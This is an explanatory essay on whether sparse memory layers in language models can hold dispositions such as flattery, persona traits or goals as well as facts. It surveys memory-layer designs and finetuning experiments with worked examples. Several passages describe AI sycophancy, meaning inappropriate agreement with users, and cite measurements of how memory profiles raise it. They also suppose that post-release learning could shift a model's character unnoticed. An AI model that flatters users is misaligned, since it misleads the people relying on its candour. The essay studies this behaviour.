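# Whether Key-Value Memory Layers Can Store Dispositions as Well as Facts

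## Facts, dispositions and the parts of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. Some models contain a memory layer, which is a large table of trainable key-value pairs. For each piece of text it processes, the model selects the few entries that match best. Researchers designed the table to hold facts. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used it to teach a trained model new facts with little loss of what the model could already do. It is much less clear whether the same table could hold a goal, a personality trait or a habit.

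After release, an assistant might learn that the user's dog is called Pepper, and it might also learn to flatter the user. The dog's name matters when the user asks for it, wants a birthday rhyme for the dog, or mentions Pepper without explaining who that is. It should make no difference to a question about tax or a broken spreadsheet. Flattery can show up in any of these conversations, because a user can seek praise about anything.

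A fact, such as a person's birthplace, is an association that matters for a narrow set of questions. A disposition is a tendency that shapes behaviour across many unrelated inputs. The distinction depends on the range of inputs each must affect, and has little to do with the length or grammar of the sentence used to express either one.

Facts and dispositions can differ in how much testing they need. A few questions will settle whether a model has learned Pepper's name, but *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,298 test messages to measure flattery. The messages cover 210 combinations of subject, persuasion tactic, stakes and the user's openness to disagreement. Agreeing with a user who is right is just being correct, so the paper counts only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that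 called for correction, qualification or resistance. A flattering model therefore has to behave like a candid one except where the user's message calls for one of those responses.

### Habits, persona traits and goals

On the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to do M in condition C when it would do M if C were the case. For example, a fragile glass would break if someone struck it. But a glass in thick packing is still fragile, even though it would survive the blow. One revision, which the entry credits to Manley and Wasserman, requires only that the object do M in a suitable proportion of the C-cases. This version fits language models rather well, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs.

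In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured dispositions through the advice models give. They wrote scenarios in which a user asks for help choosing between two actions, one of which expresses a trait such as empathy or impulsiveness. They sampled 20 responses per scenario and calculated the fraction that recommended the trait-expressing action. Across 2,262 scenarios and 25 models, the models' self-reports predicted their advice poorly. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting but then recommended the impulsive option.

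Dispositions work in different ways, and some may be easier to store than others. A habit is a fixed response to a kind of situation. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, used his own smoking as an example and called such dispositions "single-track" because they show up in nearly the same way each time. A chatbot that ends every answer with a follow-up question has a habit in this sense.

A persona trait is a way of behaving that appears across situations. Ryle's example was the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*. Jane Austen could convey her particular kind of pride only by showing what she did, said, thought and felt in many scenes, because no standard reaction would have captured it. Traits in language models seem to be less consistent. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) examined 20 behavioural patterns under four kinds of prompt and found them reproducible within each kind, but they shifted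 as the model moved from making its own decisions to giving advice or carrying out tasks. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) goes further and attributes the profiles largely to measurement error. A well-known source of such error in human testing is the tendency to agree with questionnaire items whatever they ask. Showing that a memory layer holds a trait will therefore require behavioural evidence from more than one kind of prompt.

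A goal is an outcome that an agent pursues by varying means. Psychologists distinguish goals from habits by making the outcome undesirable. For example, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unpleasant. A rat that keeps pressing has a habit, while one that stops was pressing for the food. The same test would work on a chatbot that keeps steering users towards a subscription. An experimenter could tell it that the company has withdrawn the subscription and see whether the steering stops.

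However, the test is easy to get wrong. Earlier experiments seemed to show that many people form habits after a single day of training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that participants in those experiments still wanted to earn a food even after eating it until full. They replaced food with money, so that the devalued outcome meant a financial loss, and the apparent habits became far rarer. Participants who had misunderstood the instructions were more likely to look habitual. The chatbot version has the same weakness, because a model that missed the news about the subscription would also look habitual.

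Real agents can also show both at once. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed a language-model agent in a grid world where it had to fetch a key to open a door. The agent succeeded every time. In other versions of the world, a goal-like object served no purpose but still influenced the agent's path. The paper conjectures that training had left an association between keys and progress in games, which the task in the prompt did not fully override.

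*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the more basic objection that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because it is unclear what a goal is. For example, winning a tennis match and winning it within a set number of minutes are different goals, but a quick victory fits both. This makes claims about stored goals harder to prove than claims about stored habits. It matters much less for the broader question of whether a change in a model's weights affects its behavior widely or narrowly, because an experimenter can count the behaviors that change.

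### Cases near the line

"I am vegetarian" is phrased as a fact, but it should change meal plans, restaurant tips and dinner party menus even when the request never mentions diet. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, treats it as a preference to act on. OpenAI evaluates whether ChatGPT follows preferences separately from whether it recalls facts, such as which camera a user owns. The announcement also counts "I live near San Francisco" as an implicit preference, though it looks like a plain fact, because it should make suggestions local.

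Systems that store their memories as written notes run into the same difficulty. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) includes a prompt for one such system, which requires the model to label each note as a fact, preference, intention, rule or "other". A vegetarian's remark about their diet could reasonably be labelled a fact or a preference.

"This assistant answers in German" is hard for a different reason. As information about a product, it matters to the few people who ask. If the assistant is the model itself, it governs every word of every reply, though the required behaviour varies little. Vegetarianism affects fewer conversations but calls for a different adjustment in each. We should therefore measure both the share of inputs that a piece of learning affects and the variety of responses it has to produce, because a storage method might handle either one but fail at the other.

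A model could also learn the sentence about German and go on answering in English. In Ryle's chess example, a boy who makes the permitted moves knows how to play even if he cannot state a single rule, but being able to recite the rules is not enough. People can learn to apply rules they can already state by practicing. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026) describes how repetition turns explicit strategies into automatic routines. Experiments that train a model on facts about a chatbot can test whether the model similarly goes from learning a statement to acting on it.

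To believe even a plain fact is to be disposed to act in various ways. Ryle's skater may insist that the ice will hold, but he shows his doubts by keeping to the edge of the pond and calling his children away from the middle. The distinction between facts and dispositions is therefore one of degree, with the fact about Pepper near one end and the disposition to flatter near the other.

### The parts of a transformer

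Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model that Lin and colleagues used, the list has 2,048 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, 22 in that model, and each block adds something to it. If h is the vector at one token position, a block does two things in turn (leaving out some rescaling):

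h′ = h + attention(h, vectors at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + feed-forward(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. The model computes a query from the current vector, compares it with a key at each earlier position, and adds a weighted sum of the values at those positions. This lets a model answer "What is my dog called?" when the name came up ten messages earlier.

The feed-forward layer, or MLP, works on each position separately. In this model it expands the 2,048 numbers to 8,192, applies a simple non-linear function and shrinks the result back to 2,048. Each such layer has about 50 million weights, in three matrices of 2,048 by 8,192. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes feed-forward layers as the primary carriers of factual recall. A memory layer replaces a feed-forward layer.

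The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its output to it, and after the last block the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token. A contribution that makes "Pepper" the likely next word and one that shifts the whole answer towards praise would both be lists of 2,048 numbers added to this vector, so nothing in the arithmetic prevents a memory layer's output from carrying a disposition. It is uncertain whether training would store a disposition in the layer, and whether the layer would retrieve the right entries on enough inputs.

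A model's weights, which include any memory layer, stay the same from one conversation to the next, while its activations are the numbers it computes for one particular text, including the residual stream and the keys and values of attention. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) makes a similar division to clarify what people mean by a chatbot's memory. It distinguishes information in the weights, information in the current prompt, and information in outside stores such as logs and user profiles, which the product copies into the prompt when it seems relevant. ChatGPT's memory feature, for example, supplies notes as context for new conversations.

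Dispositions can come from the prompt as well as from the weights. *EigenBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares the values models display, combined five models with five persona instructions. The instruction accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model for the other 21%. A chatbot's character in a conversation therefore depends heavily on text that anyone can edit. A change to the weights, including those in a memory layer, could alter the remainder in every conversation.

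### Finetuning, LoRA and forgetting

Finetuning is further training on a smaller body of new text. For each batch of text, the training program measures the model's prediction error, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce it, and changes each weight slightly in that direction.

LoRA is a variant that trains far fewer numbers. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. If W is 2,048 by 8,192 and the rank is 32, meaning that B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, then B and A together have 327,680 trainable numbers, about 2% of the nearly 16.8 million in W.

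Full finetuning and LoRA are both prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during training on something new. Lin and colleagues taught their model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of unrelated general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after full finetuning, by 71% after LoRA, and by 11% when they trained only a few entries of a memory layer at a time. They attribute the forgetting to the fact that every task uses the same weights, so changing them for one task disturbs the others.

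Forgetting shows that narrow training can have very wide effects, though in this case only destructive ones. The remedy keeps effects narrow by training the entries that the new text uses heavily and ordinary text seldom uses. This suits Pepper well, but it seems a poor way to store flattery, which has to appear in responses to ordinary text.

### The hypothesis

One might guess from this that a memory layer written this way can hold facts but not dispositions. If so, learning after release could not change a model's character through that layer. Developers shape a model's conduct before release and publish specifications of the personality they intend, and those specifications would still describe the model however many facts it later learned. If the guess is wrong, a stream of user data could change the model's character through a part that everyone thought stored only facts.

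This is only a guess so far. Lin and colleagues tested their method on factual recall, using trivia and questions about Wikipedia documents, although they also name personalisation as a use, such as learning a user's preference from a single message. To test the guess directly, researchers could train a disposition into the table with every other weight frozen, then check whether it appears in responses to prompts unrelated to the training text.

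The hypothesis also has a weaker form, that no set of entries can itself make a model flatter people, and a stronger form, that nothing in the table can make a model more flattering, even indirectly. There is already reason to doubt the stronger form. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of the user, placed just before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports increases of 16% to 45% with memory profiles in three models, and no significant change in a fourth. The content of the profile may not be the main cause, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues saw agreement rise even when the preceding conversation came from a different persona, while long, general analytical text lowered it slightly.

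A table full of true, dull facts about one user might have the same effect. It might also have none, because in those experiments the facts were in the model's prompt as words, whereas a memory layer adds them as vectors partway through the network.

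## How a memory layer finds a key and adds a value

At each token position, a memory layer searches its table for the entries, or slots, that best match the residual stream, and adds a vector built from them. Each slot has a key, which determines when it contributes, and a value, which is what it contributes. Both are trained weights, unlike the keys and values in attention.

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, meant the table to store facts such as celebrity birthdays and capital cities. An ordinary feed-forward layer can learn these pairs too, but they argued that a lookup would be more natural and use less compute. Whether a slot could also store part of a disposition depends on which inputs retrieve it and what the layer does with the value.

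### One lookup with four slots

The layer first turns its input x into a query q, for example by multiplying x by a trained matrix. It then computes a score for each slot, picks the k slots with the highest scores, and averages their values:

scoreᵢ = q · Kᵢ

wᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ), where j runs over the k best slots

y = Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ, over the same k slots

Kᵢ and Vᵢ are the key and value of slot i. The dot product q · Kᵢ multiplies q and Kᵢ entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when the two vectors point in a similar direction. The second line is the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Slots outside the best k get no weight.

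Suppose the table has four slots, k is 2 and the query is (2, 1):

| Slot | Key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.73 | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.27 | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | none | (−3, 1) |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −2 | none | (1, −5) |

Slots 1 and 2 win, and y = 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2) = (2.92, 0.54).

In Memory+, the improved design of Berges and colleagues, y passes through a gate before it joins the residual stream:

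output = (y ⊙ silu(xW₁)) W₂

W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If xW₁ is (3, −3), the gate is (2.86, −0.14), and multiplying y by the gate gives roughly (8.4, −0.1) before the final multiplication by W₂. This input lets the first number in y through and blocks most of the second. A different input could retrieve the same two slots but block most of the first number and let the second through.

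If the query changes to (−2, 1), slots 3 and 4 score 3 and 2, and slots 1 and 2 are no longer selected, so anything a researcher had written into slot 1 would have no effect. This suits a fact such as the name of somebody's dog, which should affect the output only when it is relevant.

If training added the same vector d to all four values, y would shift by exactly d for every query, because the weights always sum to one. A table can therefore give the residual stream a constant push, towards flattery or anything else, as long as training changes every slot, or at least every slot in common use. The gate would still strengthen or weaken the push depending on the input.

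A simpler route would be a single slot whose key matches nearly every query. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019) tried to prevent this in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*. They normalised the queries across each batch of text, which spreads them over more of the keys, and measured how unevenly a model used its slots. For their purposes, a table that gave nearly all its weight to one slot would waste the rest, but a slot that always responds could be useful for storing a disposition.

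### Product keys

Comparing the query with every key is slow in a table of a million slots, and the model has to repeat the search at every token. Lample and colleagues solved this by building each key from two halves. In the toy table, the first number of each key is 1 or −1 and the second is 1 or 0, so four half-keys make four keys, which saves nothing. But with 1,024 first halves and 1,024 second halves, 2,048 half-keys make 1,048,576 keys, and the model never has to build the full list.

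To search this table, the layer also splits the query in two. It compares the first half of the query with the 1,024 first halves of keys and keeps the k best matches, then does the same with the second halves. Combining these matches gives k × k candidate keys. Each candidate's score is the sum of its two half-scores, and the layer keeps the k candidates with the highest scores.

This shortcut always finds the k slots whose keys score highest. If a key's first half is not among the top k first halves, joining each of those k halves to the key's own second half makes k full keys that score at least as high. The layer can therefore safely ignore the original key.

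For a table of N slots, the number of comparisons falls from N to about √N + k². With 1,024² slots and a small k, Lample and colleagues estimate that this is about a thousand times fewer comparisons. In their main experiments, the table had 512² (262,144) slots, and four query networks each selected 32 of them. A single token therefore used at most 128 values, about 0.05% of the table. Adding slots takes more storage but very little extra arithmetic, so Berges and colleagues could attach 64 million slots, with 128 billion parameters, to a model with 1.3 billion.

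Product keys, however, tie slots together. In a table of a million slots, each half-key is part of 1,024 different keys, so training that changes one half-key changes which inputs all of those slots respond to. Changing a value affects only its own slot, but in Memory+ three layers at different depths share one pool of slots, so a value learned at one depth can also be used at another. Berges and colleagues found that three memory layers worked best. With six, general prediction was no better than with one, which they took as a sign that the model also needs its ordinary feed-forward layers.

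The query comes from the residual stream after attention has mixed in the earlier text, so it can reflect anything the model has computed by that depth. This might include the topic, the language, or that the user seems to want praise. In principle, a key could match "this person wants approval" whatever the conversation is about, but it is unclear whether training would ever produce such a key. *MoME* (2026) describes a memory with context-aware lookup, in which prompts that used a word in the same sense reached the same slot and a prompt that used it in another sense reached a different one. This example shows that context can change the address, though a word's sense is very different from a user's mood.

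### Engram looks up the last few tokens

In January 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Engram, a memory that does no searching (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*). Engram first merges trivial variants of tokens, such as "Apple" and "apple". At each position, it then takes the last two tokens and the last three. A hash function, a fixed formula that scrambles its input, turns each sequence into a row number that serves as its address.

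There are far more possible phrases than rows, so unrelated phrases sometimes share a row. Engram therefore uses eight hash functions for each phrase length, each with its own table, because two phrases that collide in one table will rarely collide in all of them. It joins the 16 retrieved vectors end to end into one long vector e.

Context comes in only after the lookup, through a gate:

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

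contribution = α W_V e

Here h is the residual stream, a list of d numbers, and W_K and W_V are trained matrices. The function norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. When the retrieved vector fits the context badly, α falls towards zero and the vector's contribution shrinks. A short convolution then blends in the contributions from a few earlier positions. Engram keeps the feed-forward layers and adds its output to the residual stream in two of the model's 30 blocks, the 2nd and the 15th.

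The method is attractive partly because its addresses depend only on the tokens. The computer can therefore work them out in advance and fetch the rows from ordinary memory while the graphics processor computes earlier layers. Cheng and colleagues kept a 100-billion-parameter table in ordinary memory, and this slowed the model by at most 2.8%.

The address depends only on those two or three tokens, which is a limitation when a phrase is ambiguous. *FactorEngram* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "the bank", which can mean a lender or the side of a river. Both meanings retrieve the same vector, and the single number α can only scale the whole vector up or down.

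*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) shows how narrow a written entry can be. Li trained small Engram models, the largest with 1.22 billion parameters, and wrote facts about invented users into their tables. Writing a fact raised the gate at its trigger phrase from 0.02 to 0.99 and left every other position in the test sentences bit-for-bit unchanged. But a fact stored under "My favorite spice is" had no effect on "I love the spice" until Li stored that wording too. The entries also did not combine, so a stored answer to "who is my doctor" did not help the model say where the doctor works.

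One of Li's imaginary users became a vegetarian in 2024. An entry filed under a phrase about vegetarianism would not be retrieved when she asked for a restaurant recommendation. By the same reasoning, filing flattery under every phrase people might use to fish for a compliment looks hopeless.

Some rows may still affect every reply, though, because chat models put a fixed marker before each one, so the last few tokens before the first word can be the same in every conversation. The model would retrieve the row for that sequence each time, and attention in later layers could carry its effect into the rest of the reply. Li's triggers were phrases from particular facts, so this remains a guess. If it is right, an Engram table could store "always answer in German" more easily than "flatter people who seem unsure of themselves", because the second depends on whether the user seems unsure, which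 the address doesn't encode. The gate and the later layers would have to supply that condition.

### What the tables hold after pretraining

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, fills these memory tables without anyone choosing what goes where. Researchers usually guess at the contents by comparing models with and without a memory. The table below gives percentage scores for the largest base model that Berges and colleagues tested, which had 8 billion parameters before they added the memory, and for a 26.7-billion-parameter model from Cheng and colleagues.

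| Memory | Test | What it tests | Without | With | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory+ | NaturalQuestions | facts | 25.24 | 27.06 | +1.82 |
| Memory+ | TriviaQA | facts | 63.62 | 68.15 | +4.53 |
| Memory+ | MMLU | exam questions | 59.68 | 63.04 | +3.36 |
| Memory+ | HumanEval | code | 29.88 | 31.71 | +1.83 |
| Memory+ | MBPP | code | 44.20 | 42.20 | −2.00 |
| Engram | TriviaQA | facts | 48.8 | 50.7 | +1.9 |
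| Engram | PopQA | facts | 19.2 | 19.4 | +0.2 |
| Engram | MMLU | exam questions | 57.4 | 60.4 | +3.0 |
| Engram | BBH | reasoning | 50.9 | 55.9 | +5.0 |
| Engram | ARC-Challenge | science questions | 70.1 | 73.8 | +3.7 |
| Engram | HumanEval | code | 37.8 | 40.8 | +3.0 |
| Engram | MATH | mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | +2.4 |

The two halves of the table make different kinds of comparison. Memory+ added 64 billion parameters to the existing model, with hardly any extra arithmetic, whereas Engram replaced some of the comparison model's parameters. That model was a mixture of experts, which has many alternative feed-forward networks and runs only a few of them for each token. Cheng and colleagues removed 17 of its 72 selectable experts to make room for Engram's memory table, so both models had the same total size.

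There is fairly good evidence that the table in Memory+ mostly holds facts. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a memory of one million slots raised the TriviaQA score from 32.6 to 42.9, and 64 million slots raised it to 62.1, close to the 64.0 of Llama 2 7B, which took ten times as much computation to train. The score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, rose less, from 72.7 without the memory to 75.4 with one million slots and 77.3 with 64 million.

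The results on code are weaker. The model with the memory solved three more of HumanEval's 164 problems but did worse on MBPP. It was also ahead on HumanEval and behind on MBPP when Berges and colleagues compared the models earlier in training. They describe the improvement on both coding tests as significant in their introduction, but the 8-billion-parameter results don't support that for MBPP.

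Engram looks like the opposite case, because its gains were larger on reasoning than on plain recall. It made almost no difference on PopQA, which asks for facts about people, places and works. The gain on MMLU is 3.4 points according to the abstract, but 3.0 according to the scores in the paper. One might conclude that the table holds reasoning skills as well as facts, and if it can hold skills, perhaps it can hold dispositions.

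Cheng and colleagues have a different explanation. An ordinary model needs several layers to work out what a name refers to, and a lookup can supply this straight away, leaving more layers free for reasoning. In an example they reproduce from earlier work, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented the last word as a country in its first few layers, then as a title, and only in the sixth layer as Diana herself. In support, they found that the fifth layer of the Engram model resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the comparison model.

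*NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support, using a memory with no trained contents. The memory averages the model's own input vectors for the last few tokens and adds the result to the residual stream wherever the two point in a similar direction. With this memory, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, gained 6.56 points on a test of difficult science questions and 4.26 on HumanEval, but did not improve on PopQA. A lookup can therefore improve a model's reasoning even when the memory stores nothing new. The same caution applies to dispositions, because if a model became more polite after researchers gave it a memory, the politeness could still come from its other weights.

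It is also unclear how dependable the gains are. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba tested a similar table of hashed phrases. Adding it to a model without other changes raised BBH from 53.4 to 57.6 and MATH from 32.5 to 37.3. When they removed experts to keep the total size constant, as Cheng and colleagues had done, they saw no clear improvement on the benchmarks. As they enlarged the table from 20 to 200 times the size of the model's vocabulary, the MATH score fell from 37.4 to 35.3, while C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, rose from 71.8 to 74.9. The extra rows seem to have stored knowledge, at least in Chinese.

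Cheng and colleagues also found that Engram's gate responded strongly at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and of stock phrases such as "By the way". "By the way" is phrasing rather than a fact, so the table could presumably store a chatbot's verbal tics in the same form. These would be the simplest sort of habit, a fixed string of words in a familiar place. The evidence is selective, however, because the model computes eight gate values for each token and Cheng and colleagues displayed those that best fitted the pattern.

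### Switching Engram off

Removing a table is a more direct way to find out what it holds. Cheng and colleagues turned off Engram's output in a trained model, left all the other weights unchanged and repeated the tests. The model kept 29–44% of its original performance on factual questions, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA, and 81–93% on reading comprehension. The answer to a comprehension question is in the passage, where attention can find it, so the model relies less on stored knowledge.

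Keeping 29% of its TriviaQA score without the table would take the 27-billion-parameter model from 50.7 to about 15, whereas the comparison model, which never had a table, scored 48.8. Adding Engram therefore improved recall very little overall, but the model came to depend on it heavily. During pretraining, the model apparently learned to use the table for recall that the experts would otherwise have handled.

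Cheng and colleagues warn that the rest of the model was trained only with the table present, so switching it off could add noise on tasks that mix several abilities. They therefore concentrated on the two extremes, factual knowledge and reading comprehension. As a result, the test can't show whether Engram's gains in reasoning come from anything stored in the table.

General disruption probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the same disruption did little harm to reading comprehension. But losing the table could hurt recall in particular. If the table helps the early layers recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales", a model without it might fail to retrieve facts about her that are still stored in other layers. Cheng and colleagues conclude that Engram is the main store of the model's factual knowledge, but the evidence fits almost as well if the table works partly as an index. Li found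 the same contrast between facts and reading in his much smaller models, though the effect was about a tenth as large.

Replacing the table's output with its average, rather than with zero, would keep the other layers closer to their training conditions. It would remove what is specific to each phrase but keep any part of the output that is the same for every input. A disposition might take this form, so comparing the two replacements could be informative about dispositions.

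### Dispositions remain unmeasured

None of the three papers that introduced these designs tested for refusal, persona or flattery. Lample and colleagues measured how well their models predicted news articles. Berges and colleagues tested question answering, common sense and code. Cheng and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and retrieval from long documents, but every task has a correct answer. Qu and colleagues list truthfulness among their test categories, which is closer to a disposition, but their memory has no trained table that could store one.

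This is understandable because the models in the three papers had not yet had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They had no settled way of treating users, so a test for one would have found little. But we therefore can't infer from the absence of dispositions in these results whether a table could hold them.

Some assistants already have lookup memories. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion Engram parameters and 552 billion other parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a 51-billion-parameter table and 125 billion other parameters. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that DeepSeek kept its Engram layers in blocks 2 and 15 and dropped the convolution, while Qwen kept the convolution and has a single layer, in block 2. Yang and colleagues also include Google's Gemma 3n, which looks up single tokens, and LongCat-Flash-Lite, which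 looks up short phrases and adds the result to the model's input.

All four models find their entries from the tokens alone. None uses the design that Lin and colleagues used for learning new facts, which has trained keys and a query from the residual stream. Some designs try to combine the two approaches, such as Lngram, which Yang and colleagues describe as learning its keys from the model's internal state. For now, a user's mood cannot affect which entries these large models look up.

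Early memory tables may also be hard to add facts to. When Li put new facts into the earlier of a model's two lookups, recall fell from 100% to about 25%, because later layers changed what the entry had added. Qwen's only table is in the second block, so it may have the same problem.

DeepSeek has released the weights of its model, so an outside group could switch off Engram in a finished assistant and test whether it becomes more or less flattering. They would have to interpret the result carefully, since an assistant that has lost most of its factual knowledge may agree with a mistaken user simply because it lacks the correct information.

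## How new facts are written into a few slots

Pretraining fills a memory layer with whatever helps the model predict text. Adding a fact afterwards is harder, because the slots that the model retrieves for the new text may already serve other purposes. Lin and colleagues found that their model forgot too much when they trained every slot it retrieved, and they suspected that some of those slots help with grammar or general knowledge. Their method, sparse memory finetuning, trains only the slots that the model uses much more for the new text than for ordinary text.

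### Choosing the slots

One of the facts the researchers taught the model was that the television series *Rising Damp* features a cat named Vienna. For a fact like this, they filled a batch with 64 paraphrases, ran it through the model and counted how often the model retrieved each slot. The model retrieves up to 128 slots per token, so if each paraphrase has about 12 tokens, it can make nearly 100,000 retrievals per batch.

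They then give each slot i a score:

score(i) = (c(i) / C) × log((N + 1) / (n(i) + 1))

Here c(i) is the number of times the batch retrieves slot i, and C is its total number of retrievals. N is the number of batches in the background corpus of ordinary text, and n(i) is the number of those batches that retrieve slot i at least once. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 random batches from DCLM, a large collection of pretraining text. The formula is called TF-IDF and comes from document search, where it picks out words that are frequent in one document and rare in the others.

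The log factor is about 6.9 (log 1,001) for a slot that no background batch retrieves. It falls to zero (log 1) for a slot that every background batch retrieves, so that slot scores zero however often the new text retrieves it. The table shows four hypothetical slots in a batch with 100,000 retrievals.

| Slot | Retrievals in the new batch | Background batches that retrieve it | Log factor | Score × 1,000 |
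|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 6.91 | 4.15 |
| B | 60 | 100 | 2.29 | 1.38 |
| C | 300 | 900 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| D | 700 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

If only two slots can change, they will be A and B, even though the batch retrieves D almost twelve times as often as either. Slot C would need about 66 times as many retrievals as A to match its score.

Rare knowledge gets much less protection. A slot that appears in one of the 1,000 background batches still has a log factor of 6.2, so a slot that holds an obscure fact is almost as open to change as an unused one.

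Training then adjusts the values of the t slots with the highest scores, and these slots are selected again for each batch. The keys, the other values and the rest of the model stay frozen, although every retrieved slot still contributes to the prediction.

The keys and all the earlier layers are frozen, so a given text retrieves the same slots after training as before. Training can change only what those slots contribute. A new fact or habit can therefore affect the model's output only on inputs that already retrieved the chosen slots after pretraining.

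### A thousand facts, one at a time

Lin and colleagues pretrained a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a table of one million slots, each with a value of 1,024 numbers, replaced the feed-forward layer in the 12th of 22 blocks. They then rewrote 1,000 TriviaQA questions as statements and taught them to the model one after another, with t set to 500, so each step could change 0.05% of the values in the table.

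The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as full finetuning and LoRA did. Its score on NaturalQuestions fell by 11%, compared with 89% for full finetuning and 71% for LoRA. These are percentages of a low starting score. The ordinary model seems to have begun at about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an 89% fall is a drop of roughly 0.12.

The choice of optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, accounts for only part of the gap. Lin and colleagues first used AdamW for every method. AdamW gives each weight its own step size, keeps moving weights in the direction of recent steps and shrinks them slightly, and the team suspected that this interacts badly with sparse training. The sparse method already forgot less than the others under AdamW, and it forgot even less under SGD, a simpler optimiser. Full finetuning didn't benefit in the same way. At its best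 learning rate under SGD, it scored 0.65 on the new facts, while the sparse method scored above 0.7, and its NaturalQuestions score fell to 0.01.

In another experiment, Lin and colleagues trained the model on the Wikipedia documents behind 100 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. They split the documents into 1,824 passages and filled each batch with machine-written variations on a single passage. They raised t to 10,000 because a passage contains more than one fact. Full finetuning and LoRA matched the sparse method on the questions this time, probably because the text was more varied, but they still caused much more forgetting.

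The limit t applies to each step, not to the whole run, so a long series of narrow updates could add up to a broad change. A thousand steps that each update 500 slots could change up to half of a table of one million slots. The document experiment made about 18 million selections from a table of that size, enough in principle to reach every slot. The true numbers may be far lower, since related passages will select many of the same slots.

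### How many slots a fact needs

If training changes only values, the model can learn to answer a question only when the question retrieves at least one changed slot. The question isn't in the training data, so the training program has to identify those slots using only the paraphrases.

Lin and colleagues identified the slots that the model retrieves both for every paraphrase of a fact and for the question about it. This "core set" typically has 100 to 500 slots. Training far fewer was often enough for the model to answer the question. The fact about the cat in *Rising Damp* has a core set of 169 slots, but the model could answer after training 25. The length of the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin's ban has a core set of 477 and also needed 25. The name of the first US-born golfer to win the British Open has a core set of 193 and needed 100.

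A core set probably overstates how widely the model stores a fact, because it includes any slot that nearly every English sentence retrieves, and TF-IDF would give such slots a low score. In the examples Lin and colleagues show, the high-scoring slots mostly match the core set and often appear where a name begins or ends. This is a qualitative impression from a few sentences, but it fits the idea that the method finds slots tied to particular people and things.

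Lin and colleagues also tested ranking slots only by their retrievals in the new batch, without the background part of the score. The model learned about as much but forgot more, and the difference grew when they trained only 50 slots per step. The memory layer offers little protection against forgetting without slot selection. When they finetuned the entire memory model, it forgot much more than under any of the selective methods.

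The background corpus determines which slots the score protects. When Lin and colleagues used the TriviaQA questions as the background, the model learned slightly less and forgot considerably more, because the score no longer reflected which slots other kinds of text rely on. NaturalQuestions worked about as well as DCLM, but this is less reassuring because NaturalQuestions was also the test for forgetting. They add that the score protects slots that many NaturalQuestions questions share, and that preserving every answer might require protecting any slot that even one question uses.

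### Adding a memory to a finished assistant

Few existing models have a memory layer of this kind, and pretraining a new model with one is expensive. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) therefore added memory layers to Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small assistant with about half a billion parameters. They replaced three of its feed-forward layers with untrained memory layers. This damaged the model, so they trained the new layers on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations between people and an assistant, before teaching it any facts.

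They also proposed another way to score slots, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the score is

score(i) = p(i) × log(p(i) / b(i))

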